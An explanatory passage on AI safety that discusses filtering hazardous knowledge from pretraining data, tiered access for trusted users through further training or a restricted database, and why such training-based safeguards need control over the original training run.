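Developers of closed models can also screen requests and answers, so for them filtering adds another layer of protection. Rathi and Radford suggest offering the public a filtered model and giving trusted users one with the full knowledge. The developer could make the second by training the filtered model further on the missing material, which should take much less compute than a new pretraining run. Alternatively, O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting a filtered model consult a restricted database when it works for trusted users,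 in which case its ability to use facts from the prompt becomes an advantage.

All these pretraining strategies require control over the original training run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists access to the training pipeline, large datasets and substantial computation among the requirements for training-based safeguards. A company that builds on another developer's base model can't change the data that model was pretrained on. It can train the model further on documents about the character it wants the model to have, then check whether their effect lasts through its own post-training.
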